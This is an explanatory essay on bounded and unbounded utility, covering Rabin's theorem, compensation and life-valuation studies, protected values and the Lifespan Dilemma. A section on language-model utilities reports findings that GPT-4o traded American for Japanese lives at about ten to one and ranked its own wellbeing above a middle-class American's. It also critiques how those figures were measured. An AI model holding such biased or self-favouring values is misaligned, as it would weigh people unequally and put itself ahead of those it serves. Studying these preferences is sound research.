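The left-hand side is the value of 110 dollars, each worth at least u′(w + 110). The right-hand side is the value of 100 dollars, each worth at most u′(w − 100). So

110·u′(w + 110) ≤ 100·u′(w − 100)

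and u′(w + 110) is at most 10/11 of u′(w − 100). These two levels of wealth are $210 apart. Since she refuses the bet at every level, her marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its value with every further $210. After $2,100 it is below 39 per cent of what it was, and after $21,000 it is below a hundredth of 1 per cent.

Let one more dollar at her present wealth again be worth one unit. The first $210 of a prize adds at most 210 units, the next $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even an endless prize adds no more than

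210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310 units.

Her utility therefore has a low upper bound. If she refuses an offer of a trillion dollars to leave her town, we can't conclude that leaving would lower her utility by more than 2,310 units.

This bound is looser than Rabin's calculation and does not quite prove his result for a loss of $1,000. By the same reasoning, her marginal utility rises by at least a tenth for every $210 she loses, so losing $1,000 lowers her utility by at least about 1,209 units, which is still less than 2,310. The looser bound shows only that she refuses when the loss is about $1,640 or more.

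We can get down to $1,000 by comparing blocks of $110. At any level of wealth, the next $110 is worth at most as much as the last $100, because she refuses the bet. The last $100 is worth at most 10/11 of the last $110, because the ten extra dollars lie lower and so are each worth at least as much as the average dollar in the $100 above them. Each block of $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the block below it. If the next $110 is worth A, all gains above her present wealth are together worth at most 11A. The nine blocks just below her present wealth, which total $990, are worth at least 1.1A, 1.21A and so on, or about 14.9A together. Losing $1,000 would therefore lower her utility by more than any prize could raise it.

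### Replies to Rabin

Many people would turn down the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 trillion. At least one of the theorem's premises must therefore be false for those who would turn down the small bet but take the large one.

One candidate is the premise that they refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility refuses it only if (w + 110)(w − 100) is no more than w², that is, if her wealth is at most $1,100. With $100,000 she accepts it, so the theorem does not apply to her. Refusing the bet once, or at several nearby levels of wealth, does not show that utility is bounded.

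For a particular large sum, though, the premise need not hold at every level of wealth. Suppose a risk-averse woman with $100,000 would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth up to $200,000, and we don't know what she would do beyond that. Her marginal utility at $200,000 is at most (10/11)^476 of its present value, or about 2 × 10^−20, and it can't rise again. So even if her utility is unbounded, the part of a trillion-dollar prize that takes her above $200,000 adds less than a ten-millionth of a unit. The prize would have to be far larger than 10^20 dollars for that part to make a noticeable difference.

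The other main reply is that people compare each outcome of a bet with what they have now, rather than considering the total wealth they would end up with, and that they dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. Economists call such preferences reference-dependent. Suppose each dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. The small bet is then worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45, so this person refuses it however rich she is. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount over $2,000. She refuses the small bet because she dislikes losing, even though each further dollar she gains is worth as much to her as the first. Rabin himself suspected that aversion to losses was the main explanation.

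A third reply keeps expected utility but applies it to income, the amount won or lost, instead of total wealth. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, attributes this reply to Cox and Sadiraj, who argued that only expected utility of wealth has Rabin's problem. Rabin's proof links the bets because a dollar gained at one level of wealth is the same dollar that the person could lose at a higher level. If she values only the change, refusing the bet at every level of wealth shows only how she compares a loss of $100 with a gain of $110, which implies nothing about larger sums. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this because the prizes can be anything, including changes in wealth, but other economists object that it is just reference dependence.

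Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to a general class of alternatives to expected utility, so giving up expected utility is not enough to avoid the problem. We therefore need to know whether someone's caution about small bets comes from the falling value of money or from a dislike of losses before we use it to predict how she will respond to an enormous prize. The trade-off questions about investments help separate the two, because all their outcomes are gains.

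### Exchange rates from the choices of language models

Researchers have also fitted growth models to the choices of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes to a model and made it answer "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

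To turn these frequencies into utilities, they assumed that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a random variation with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two variances add up to 1, for example, a model that chooses x 84 per cent of the time has an average utility for x one unit higher than for y. The size of a difference therefore comes from how consistently the model chooses, whereas the standard gamble takes it from a probability at which the agent is indifferent. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 per cent of comparisons that the researchers had held back, against about 50 per cent when they simulated random answers.

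For each good X, such as lives saved in a certain country, they then fitted a logarithmic curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

An exchange rate is how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of units of another. From these curves, the researchers concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's.

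If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second at every quantity. If a differs, the exchange rate changes with the quantity. For example, if the first good has utility ln N and the second 0.8·ln N, one unit of the first is worth one unit of the second, but 100 units are worth about 316, and 10,000 are worth 100,000. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate for each pair, which hides any such change.

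They report that the logarithm often fits very well. In the wellbeing comparisons, they left out any person or AI system whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. Their plot of the fit for GPT-4o covers about 0.1 to 10 years of life in good health. Quantities in that range differ by at most a factor of 100, yet the axis of their exchange-rate chart runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate more extreme than 100 to 1 depends on extending at least one curve beyond the plotted range.

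The wording of the question also affects the results. The researchers found that GPT-4o ranked outcomes in much the same way when they changed the language, the phrasing or the labels of the options. But in an online discussion of the paper, a critic reworded the question more thoroughly and reran the comparisons of lives. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Exchange rates are very sensitive to such changes because they grow exponentially with the gap in utility. When two goods have the same a, halving the gap turns a rate of 10 into about 3.2, although the ranking stays the same.

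*Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates*, by Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models, and published rates now exist for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 as well. Such results can show whether a pattern persists across models, but studies using the same kind of question can't rule out that the wording produces the pattern.

A good logarithmic fit is also no evidence that a model's utility is unbounded. The function N/(N + 1) stays below 1 for all positive N, but between 0.1 and 10 it looks much like a logarithm. We can scale its values at 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2 and 10 so that utility rises by 4 units in total, about the height of the GPT-4o plot. The best logarithmic curve then has a mean squared error of about 0.02, well within the researchers' limit of 0.05.

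Even exact exchange rates wouldn't reveal a ceiling on utility. If ten American lives and one Japanese life have the same utility, their utilities stay equal after we apply any increasing function to all utilities, including one that levels off at a ceiling. A model that trades lives at ten to one might therefore prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number of people over saving one person for certain, or it might refuse every such gamble. To find out which, we would have to offer it gambles with prizes that large.

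## When people refuse any price

An exchange rate between two goods exists only if some amount of one makes up for losing the other. When economists and psychologists ask people for such amounts, some say that no amount would be enough. Only some of their reasons concern how utility grows.

### Paying to keep something and being paid to give it up

Suppose the woman with $100,000 must leave her home town unless she pays a fee. The most she would pay to stay is her willingness to pay. If she is free to stay and someone offers her money to leave, the least she would take is her willingness to accept. Her $100,000 limits what she can pay but not what she can demand.

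Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, attributed the gap between what a person would pay to keep a good and what she would accept to give it up to how well the things money buys can replace it. The two amounts are nearly equal when the good has close substitutes. If it has none, she can pay at most her income to keep it, but there may be no sum large enough to compensate her for losing it.

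The bounded growth model from the trillion-dollar offer shows how this happens. One unit is again the value to her of one more dollar at her present wealth. Gaining x dollars adds 100,000·x/(100,000 + x) units, and losing y dollars takes away 100,000·y/(100,000 − y). If leaving the town costs her c units, then

most she would pay = 100,000·c/(100,000 + c)

least she would accept = 100,000·c/(100,000 − c), provided that c is below 100,000.

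| Cost of leaving, in units | Most she would pay to stay | Least she would accept to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $99.90 | $100.10 |
| 10,000 | $9,091 | $11,111 |
| 50,000 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
| 90,000 | $47,368 | $900,000 |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | no sum is enough |
| 300,000 | $75,000 | no sum is enough |

A woman in the last two rows truthfully says that no amount of money would make her leave, but she would not give up all her savings to stay. With logarithmic utility, she would always have a price. If leaving lowered her utility by 300,000 units, she would pay up to about $95,000 to stay and accept about $1.9 million to leave.

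Both amounts depend only on how she ranks sure outcomes, so they fit more than one attitude to risk. For example, the value of money could have a limit for her only if she leaves, as we supposed earlier. In the row where leaving lowers her utility by 100,000 units under the original model, her utility from wealth w could instead be w in the town and 100,000·w/(w + 100,000) elsewhere. She would still pay $50,000 to stay and refuse every offer to leave. But as long as she lives in the town, every dollar is worth the same to her, so she would accept an even chance of losing $50,000 or winning $60,000. Under the original model, she would refuse to risk $50,000 on an even chance of any prize.

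Horowitz's *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes the usual experiment, in which one person receives a coffee mug and says what she would sell it for, while another says what he would pay for one. Across many studies of different goods, the selling price has averaged about seven times the buying price. A later meta-analysis found a ratio of 3.28 overall, 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. It also found a smaller gap for ordinary private goods than for goods without a market, as Hanemann's explanation predicts.

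A lack of substitutes can't explain a large gap between the buying and selling prices of a mug, though. Under the model in the table, someone who would pay $5 for a mug would sell it for about a twentieth of a cent more. A dislike of losses is a more likely cause. *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1994) reports that the two prices converged for candy bars and mugs but stayed apart for a reduced health risk, even after people had traded repeatedly and had full information. A lack of substitutes therefore probably matters for health. But a ratio of five or seven isn't evidence that anyone's price is infinite, since a single infinite demand would make the average infinite too.

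### How much risk of death money can buy

Hardly anyone would accept immediate death for a sum they could neither spend nor pass on, yet people take slightly more dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay. In the 1970s, Michael Jones-Lee and other economists built models that account for both choices. *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts* (Linnerooth, 1975) compares these models.

Let L(w) be a woman's utility if she survives with wealth w, set the utility of dying at 0, and assume for now that money is worthless to her if she dies. She faces no risk at present. If she accepts a probability p of dying in return for x dollars, her expected utility is (1 − p)·L(w + x). The smallest payment she would accept therefore satisfies

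L(w + x) = L(w)/(1 − p).

Suppose that L approaches an upper limit M but never reaches it. Once L(w)/(1 − p) is as large as M, no payment is enough. She refuses every sum if the risk is at or above

p* = 1 − L(w)/M,

which is less than 1 because her life is already worth something to her.

For example, let her utility be L(w) = 9.5 + w/(w + 100,000). With $100,000 her utility is 10, and no amount of money can raise it to 10.5. The critical risk is 1 − 10/10.5, or 1 in 21. The table compares her with someone whose utility is 10 + ¼·ln(w/100,000), which has no upper limit.

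| Risk of death | Smallest payment, bounded utility | Smallest payment, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $40 | $40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $4,086 | $4,085 |
| 1 in 100 | about $50,600 | about $49,800 |
| 4 in 100 | $1 million | about $429,000 |
| 1 in 10 | no sum is enough | about $8.4 million |
| 1 in 2 | no sum is enough | about $2 × 10^22 |

The two people ask almost the same price for every risk up to 1 in 100. Wages in dangerous jobs show what people charge for small risks, so we can't infer from them whether people would refuse some larger risk at any price.

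The critical risk also depends on what money can do after her death. Suppose she cares about her children's inheritance. If no inheritance could make dying worth more than 5 utils to her, the critical risk rises from 1 in 21 to 1 in 11. If the value she places on their inheritance has no limit, a large enough sum would persuade her to accept even certain death.

Economists turn the price of a small risk into a "value of a statistical life". If 100,000 people each accept $40 for a 1 in 100,000 risk, they receive $4 million in total, and we expect one of them to die. In the simple model that Linnerooth sets out, this value is L(w)/[P·L′(w)], where P is the chance of surviving and L′(w) is what one more dollar adds to a survivor's utility. Here that is 10/0.0000025, or $4 million. If she already had an even chance of dying, she would be less likely to have a use for her money, so the figure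 would double to $8 million even though being alive would be worth no more to her. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect and argue that governments should correct for it when they decide how much to spend on safety.

### Broome's objection to pricing lives

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, rejects the use of such prices to judge projects that will kill people. One form of cost-benefit analysis tests whether those who gain from a project could fully compensate those who lose. If someone will die, full compensation is impossible, because no finite sum is of any use to the victim. The economist E. J. Mishan proposed asking people instead how much compensation they want for the risk, which gives a finite total.

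Broome replies with a series of cases. Suppose a computer has put the names of the victims in a sealed box. If the government opens the box, the victims refuse every offer and the project fails. If it keeps the box shut, everyone accepts a small payment for a small risk, and the same people die. Mishan's method would also favour a project that kills a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify over one that kills a single known person. And if people ask nothing for a one-in-ten-million risk, a project could kill five people in a country of fifty million at no cost. In Broome's view, the low prices reflect only the victims' ignorance of who they are, and a government that relies on those prices is exploiting that ignorance.

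One reply is that a person can charge $40 for a small risk and refuse any sum for certain death without being confused, because a single utility function yields both answers in the table. Linnerooth credits the economist Theodore Bergstrom with this point. It removes the apparent inconsistency, but it doesn't make keeping the box shut fair.

Another reply is that most public projects have no fixed list of victims. If a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies. In Broome's cases, a definite number of people are certain to die. The difference shrinks as the expected number of deaths grows. With twenty expected deaths, the chance that everyone survives is about one in 500 million.

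Broome does not infer from any of this that a life has infinite value. He compares money with roses. Perhaps no number of roses would compensate someone for a day of rain, but nobody would conclude that a dry day is infinitely valuable. The woman in the example also values her life at a finite 10 utils above death, although no gain of money could compensate her for certain death. Even losing all her money would be less bad for her than death, since she would still have 9.5 utils.

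In a more recent article, *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for using willingness to pay in its 2023 estimate of the harm from carbon emissions. He objects that the agency applies no distributional weights, which would adjust for how much a dollar is worth to different people. He argues that it should compare people's wellbeing directly.

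### Values that people say they would never trade

People may refuse any sum of money to die because they couldn't spend it, but they also refuse trades whose benefits they or others would live to enjoy. Psychologists call a value protected if someone says no benefit could justify giving it up. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca proposed that these values express absolute rules about actions, not judgments about consequences. Their proposal predicts that people who hold such values will say a small violation is as bad as a large one.

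Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, tested how firm such statements are. They interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting all the trees in an old-growth forest or building a dam that threatens many fish with extinction. In 57 per cent of the answers, the students said the action was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would justify it, they could often name one, but they withdrew only about 10 per cent of their refusals.

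A later experiment with 63 people included a comparison group. Among participants who had to look for justifying benefits for only half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed at about 46 per cent on the others. Some people had evidently not considered the possible benefits, but most refusals remained after they were asked to do so.

Varying the probability of harm had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms included deaths from allergy and the extinction of a wild plant. A value counted as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table gives the share of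 cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Probability of the harm | Approved, protected value | Approved, no protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

An agent who maximizes expected utility and regards the harm as infinitely bad would never approve the wheat. Someone who approves it at a risk of 1 in 10 million shows that the harm is at most ten million times as bad for her as the benefit is good, which is a very loose but finite limit. Her refusal at 1 in 10 shows only that the harm is at least ten times as bad as the benefit is good. It doesn't show that the utility of benefits has a ceiling, because each question offered a fixed benefit.

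Some participants may have approved the wheat while regarding the harm as infinitely bad, because they treated a 1 in 10 million chance as zero. Baron and Leshner therefore also varied the amount of harm. They asked 52 people about ten harms, including extinctions and cases of racial discrimination, and varied the number of occurrences from 1 to 125. People accepted larger harms less often, and this effect did not differ significantly in size between protected and other values. People with protected values accepted the policy more than half the time when it carried a 1 in 10 million chance of a single occurrence. An absolute rule that ignored quantity would not produce this pattern.

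Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". That fits many of their respondents, but in the wheat experiment people with protected values refused in most cases even at the lowest risk. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* also suggests that these values can be stable. It found that people who held them strongly gave the same answers however the researchers worded the options, while the wording strongly affected people who held few. All these questions were hypothetical, and Baron and Leshner make no claim about how people would behave.

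### Prices that depend on the other options

Even people who do name a price may not have a stable one. *Inconsistency in risk preferences* (Vlaev, 2011) describes an experiment in which people bid money to avoid painful electric shocks. They offered much more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were mild than when the others were severe. They also offered more when they received 80 pence to spend on each trial instead of 40, although the extra money hardly changed their total wealth. In similar work on gambles, the range of options almost completely determined how much risk people took.

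If the same holds for very large sums, someone might ask for more to leave her town after seeing a list of offers that goes up to $1 billion than after seeing one that stops at $1 million. We could then mistake an effect of the list for a fact about her utility.

Not every study finds such effects. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* (Poliquin, 2010) cites earlier work by Jane Beattie, whose subjects changed the weight they gave to money and other attributes only when the range carried useful information. Poliquin's own 76 participants stated what would compensate for losses of three sizes, such as three numbers of extinct species. A wider range of losses should have led to a wider range of compensation. It did for people without protected values, but hardly at all for those who held them and still named a figure. *Are Morally Motivated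 Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices* reports that one way of measuring preferences reproduced this apparent insensitivity to quantity, while another made people with protected values more sensitive to quantity than others.

### Telling the reasons apart

A limit on what money can add explains some refusals, but not all. In one of Baron and Leshner's surveys, 50 people marked what would make each of 15 actions acceptable. They marked economic benefits in 11 per cent of cases and saving a human life in 30 per cent. Someone who would cut down a forest to save a life but not for any economic gain may find money a poor substitute for forests. But in 38 per cent of cases, respondents could imagine no situation in which the action was acceptable. The limits of money alone can't explain those answers, since the question allowed benefits of every kind.

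Many of these people may be following a moral rule about their own actions. Baron and Leshner cite earlier findings that people with a protected value for forests think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change nothing. They also asked participants how many children a vaccine could kill before they would refuse to use it to save 1,000. Participants with more protected values tended to set lower limits on harms of this kind. Someone who refuses to cut down a forest for money because of such a rule may still spend little to save one from a natural fire. To find out how bad she considers the loss itself, we would have to ask about a forest that nobody chose to destroy.

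A refusal can also be a protest against the question. Survey researchers call a refusal to put a dollar value on something such as a forest a "protest response", and some try to avoid it by asking whether the person would accept a stated sum. The form of the question seems to matter. Poliquin's participants gave up 17 per cent of their protected values when they had to judge particular trades, but only 3 per cent when they had to supply a figure. The instructions for the second task reminded them that they could answer "never", which may explain part of the difference.

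Finally, respondents may not believe the probabilities the researcher gives them. The wheat survey asked people to imagine that the probabilities came from the most objective source possible. Even so, in 16 per cent of cases they agreed that the wheat would be acceptable if we were certain of no harm, but that we could never be certain. If someone hears "1 in 10 million" but assumes 1 in 1,000, her refusal shows only that the harm is at least a thousand times as bad as the benefit is good. A researcher who relies on the stated probability will conclude that it is at least ten million times as bad.

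## Chains of ever larger offers, and the costs of bounded and unbounded utility

Some people would refuse any price for something they value, and some want more of a good without limit. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". He claims there is no number of years N for which he would prefer an 80.0001 per cent chance of living N years to an 80 per cent chance of living forever plus a 0.0001 per cent chance of living a googolplex (10^(10^100)) years. From this preference, he concludes that his utility function is unbounded.

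### What a preference for living forever implies

Let U(N) be his utility for N more years of life, and set the utility of dying now at 0. His preference means that, for every N,

0.800001 · U(N) ≤ 0.8 · U(forever) + 0.000001 · U(googolplex)

A bounded function can satisfy this. Suppose that U(N) = N/(N + 100), which never reaches 1, and that living forever has utility 2. The left-hand side then stays below 0.800001, while the right-hand side is more than 1.6. Someone with these utilities prefers living forever to any finite life, but assigns nothing a utility above 2.

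Yudkowsky's conclusion does follow if a long enough finite life can take the place of living forever. For every N, there is then some M such that he prefers an 80 per cent chance of M years plus a 0.0001 per cent chance of a googolplex years to an 80.0001 per cent chance of N years. Writing G for a googolplex, we can rearrange this as

U(M) − U(G) > 1.00000125 × [U(N) − U(G)]

If he prefers N years to a googolplex years, for some N larger than a googolplex, then the inequality gives us an M whose advantage over a googolplex years is more than 1.00000125 times N's advantage. We can then repeat the step with M in place of N. The advantage at least doubles about every 555,000 steps, so it eventually exceeds any limit.

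In reply to McGee's argument from an infinite series of bets, Yudkowsky writes, "The utility function is not up for grabs". He means that if our decisions go badly, we should change how we make them, not what we want. But in *The Lifespan Dilemma* he describes a series of offers that leaves him confused about his own preferences.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

A person has an 80 per cent chance of living 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, Omega offers to lengthen the possible life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and reduce the chance of getting it to 79.99992 per cent. Omega then offers more trades for free. Each trade multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999 and makes the new lifespan 10 to the power of the old one, which adds another 10 to the tower of exponents. After about 2.3 billion trades, the tower is about 2.3 billion tens high, and the chance of survival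 is 1 in 10^1000.

Omega now offers to restore the original gamble for another penny. Anyone who accepts has paid two cents to end up where she started. Her preferences are not transitive, because she prefers each gamble to the one before it but prefers the first to the last.

Yudkowsky credits the argument to Wei Dai, who pointed out that someone with unbounded utility for years of life would give up an 80 per cent chance of a very long life for a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer one. Aumann's objection to unbounded utility, which Lehmann summarises, concerns the same kind of gamble. The chain of offers makes the gamble harder to reject, because anyone who rejects it must also refuse some trade in the chain, and each trade looks favourable.

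Whether a trade really is a bargain depends on the growth model. Suppose the person has a probability p of living L years, and Omega offers L′ years instead. If we ignore the penny, she should accept when

0.999999 · p · U(L′) > p · U(L), that is, when U(L′)/U(L) > 1/0.999999

The trade must therefore increase the utility of the long life by slightly more than a millionth. The probability p cancels out, so if a trade is worth making at 80 per cent, it is also worth making at 1 in 10^1000.

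If utility is linear in years, every trade multiplies it by an enormous factor, so she accepts them all. The same is true if utility is logarithmic, because taking the logarithm only removes one 10 from the tower.

If U(L) = L/(L + 100), she refuses the first trade, because her original 10^(10^10) years already put her utility so close to its limit of 1 that no extension of her life could raise it by a millionth. In general, if utility has a limit M, she refuses every such trade once U(L) is at least 0.999999·M.

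A third person's utility equals h, the number of tens in the tower. Ten years have a utility of 1 for her and ten billion years a utility of 2, so she is indifferent between ten years for sure and an even chance of ten billion. Each trade raises her utility from h to h + 1, and she accepts if (h + 1)/h is greater than 1/0.999999, that is, when h is below 999,999. She therefore accepts about a million trades, which leave her with about a 29 per cent chance of living that long. If Omega then adds two tens at a time, she continues until the tower is about two million tens high. If Omega doubles the height of the tower with each trade, she never stops.

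The table also includes a bounded function that grows more slowly.

| Utility of L years, or of a tower of h tens | Trades accepted | Remaining chance of the long life |
|---|---|---|
| L | all 2.3 billion | 1 in 10^1000 |
| L/(L + 100) | none | 80% |
| h/(h + 1,000) | about 31,000 | about 77.5% |
| h | about 1 million | about 29% |

Accepting a single trade shows only that a person's utility was still rising by more than a millionth at that point. The people in the last two rows both accept the first trade and eventually refuse one, although only one of them has bounded utility. They differ in how they respond when Omega makes better offers. If utility is unbounded, some lifespan L is always long enough to justify the next reduction in her chance p of living that long, so a suitable series of offers can bring p as close to zero as we like. If utility has a limit M, no series of offers can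 do this. Each trade she accepts raises her expected utility p·U(L), which is never more than p·M, so p can't fall below 0.8·U(L₀)/M, where L₀ is the original lifespan.

Yudkowsky also describes a better offer, made to a person who has an 80 per cent chance of living for as many years as a tower of ten tens. Omega offers her a tower whose height is that number, in exchange for reducing her chance by one part in ten billion. Even a person whose utility is the height of the tower would gain far more than she needs to justify accepting. Omega adds that some functions grow even faster.

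### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

All these calculations assume that the person maximises expected utility. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that giving up this assumption doesn't solve the problem. In its example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

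Each ticket seems better than the one before, but the last seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for comparing such prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is some finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight decrease from p to q such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite payoff.
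- Non-transitivity: "better than" is not transitive.

To prove this, suppose a theory is not timid. Then, under some definition of a slight decrease in probability, a large enough payoff always makes up for such a decrease. Suppose that lowering a probability by 0.1 per cent of its value counts as slight.

1. Start with any payoff x for sure. Some payoff y₁ is large enough that getting it with probability 0.999 is better.
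2. For the same reason, some payoff y₂ with probability 0.999² is better than y₁ with probability 0.999.
3. We can continue in this way until the probability is as small as we like. To reach one in a trillion takes about 27,600 steps.
4. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than x for sure.

Since x and the final probability could be anything, the theory is reckless.

Someone might define a slight decrease so that the steps shrink near some threshold, such as 1 per cent, and never reach it. Beckstead and Thomas rule this out by requiring every probability to count as close to all those in some interval around it. Once the steps get close enough to 1 per cent, one more slight decrease reaches it, and another goes below it.

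An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless about a good if her utility for it is unbounded above, and timid if it is bounded above. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. A chance p of y then has the value r(p)·u(y), where the weight r(p) may be much smaller than p but is above zero, so an agent who follows this theory is also reckless if u is unbounded. Ignoring small probabilities altogether can prevent recklessness, but it makes her timid near the cut-off.

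Beckstead and Thomas do not discuss non-transitivity in depth. The Lifespan Dilemma already illustrates its drawback, since a person who prefers each new gamble to the last but also wants the original one back can lose her pennies for nothing.

### The costs of unbounded utility

The person who accepts the devil's last ticket gives up a sure year of life and almost certainly gets nothing. If the devil never stops making offers and she always accepts, she loses everything for certain, because 0.999^n approaches zero as n grows. She would do better to stop after some fixed number of trades, but whatever number she chooses, one more would be better, so she has no best plan.

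The problem is worse if infinite payoffs are possible. Suppose living happily forever is possible and better than any finite life. However small the chance, a reckless agent prefers that chance of a long enough finite life to 100 years for sure, and the same chance of living forever is at least as good as the chance of the long finite life. The same reasoning applies to any finite life, so she prefers any chance of living forever to it. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. Only proof that an infinite payoff is impossible would persuade such an agent to take a finite one instead.

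This applies to Yudkowsky if his utility for finite lives is unbounded and he prefers living forever to all of them. Living forever would then have infinite utility for him, which violates the continuity axiom. The bounded function that gave living forever a utility of 2 avoids this. It gives 100 years of life a utility of 0.5, so someone with that function would give up those years for a chance of living forever only if the chance were greater than one in four.

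Beckstead and Thomas also show that every reckless theory, even one that doesn't use expected utility, has trouble with gambles like the St Petersburg gamble. Still, they see some hope of explaining away our dislike of recklessness. We can't really imagine payoffs that grow without limit. When someone offers us an enormous prize, we also wonder whether we are being tricked or have misjudged the evidence, although the example rules out both. If the probabilities really were known, accepting might be reasonable.

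### The costs of bounded utility

If utility has an upper limit, even enormous gains add almost none near it. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of ten billion happy years is close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra years, so the first gamble is better.

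The choice depends on how quickly utility approaches its limit. With the function 1 − 2^(−L/100), every century of life halves the remaining distance to the limit. After ten billion years, that distance is less than 1 in 10^30,000,000, so the extra second of misery determines the choice. With L/(L + 100), the remaining distance is about 10^−8, and a second of happy life at the start is worth about 3 × 10^−10. The agent then takes the second gamble unless a second of misery is more than about thirty times as bad for her as a second of happiness is good.

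A timid agent can also give up a vast and likely gain to avoid a small and unlikely loss. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. A modified mechanism saves 10,000 lives, but has a 1 per cent chance of failing and saving only 999. A further modification saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each modification seems clearly better than the last. After 1,000 of them, the mechanism saves 10^1003 lives, or none if it fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 per cent, and a timid theory may imply that the final mechanism is no better than the original.

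Suppose such an agent's utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000). She accepts the first six modifications and refuses the seventh, which would raise the number of people saved from one billion to ten billion if the mechanism works, but lower it from 994 to 993 if it fails. She turns down a 99 per cent chance of saving nine billion more people to avoid a 1 per cent chance of saving one fewer. If her utility levelled off more slowly, she would refuse a later modification, with even more lives at stake.

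A lower limit on utility has similar effects for suffering. If ten billion years of misery come close to the limit, then a 50 per cent chance of 10^80 such years is better than a 51 per cent chance of ten billion. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to accept, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

We might still favour bounded utility because it keeps us from acting on remote possibilities, but it can also make them more important. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe a long and happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the records are false.

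If the records are true, the world may already be so close to the limit that only a billionth of the range of utility remains, so a policy that benefits everyone adds at most a billionth. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the records are false, and that a second policy would help a few people only in that case, adding a hundredth. The second policy then adds ten times as much expected utility, so the agent should choose it even though it will almost certainly help no one.

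### Lives in distant places and times

The utopians' choice depends on the past, which they can't change. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories always allow events beyond our influence to affect our choices in strange ways. In *Summary*, Francis illustrates this with attempts to save lives in a distant galaxy.

Suppose we can take either a 1 in 2 chance of saving 10^18 people or a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving a billion. The first option is obviously better. Now suppose that someone in another galaxy also tries to save a billion people, and that, whichever option we choose, they succeed in exactly the cases where our first option would. The table gives the total number of people saved.

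| Our choice | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/200,000 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to save 10^18 | 10^18 + 10^9 | 0 | 0 |
| Try to save 10^9 | 10^9 | 10^9 | 0 |

If the utility of saving n people is again n/(n + 1,000), the first row has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5, and the second has about 0.5000045. The distant rescue makes the second option better, although it doesn't affect the people we can save and is outside our control. A billion rescued people already bring the utility close to its limit, so rescuing someone matters more in the rare case where nobody else would be saved.

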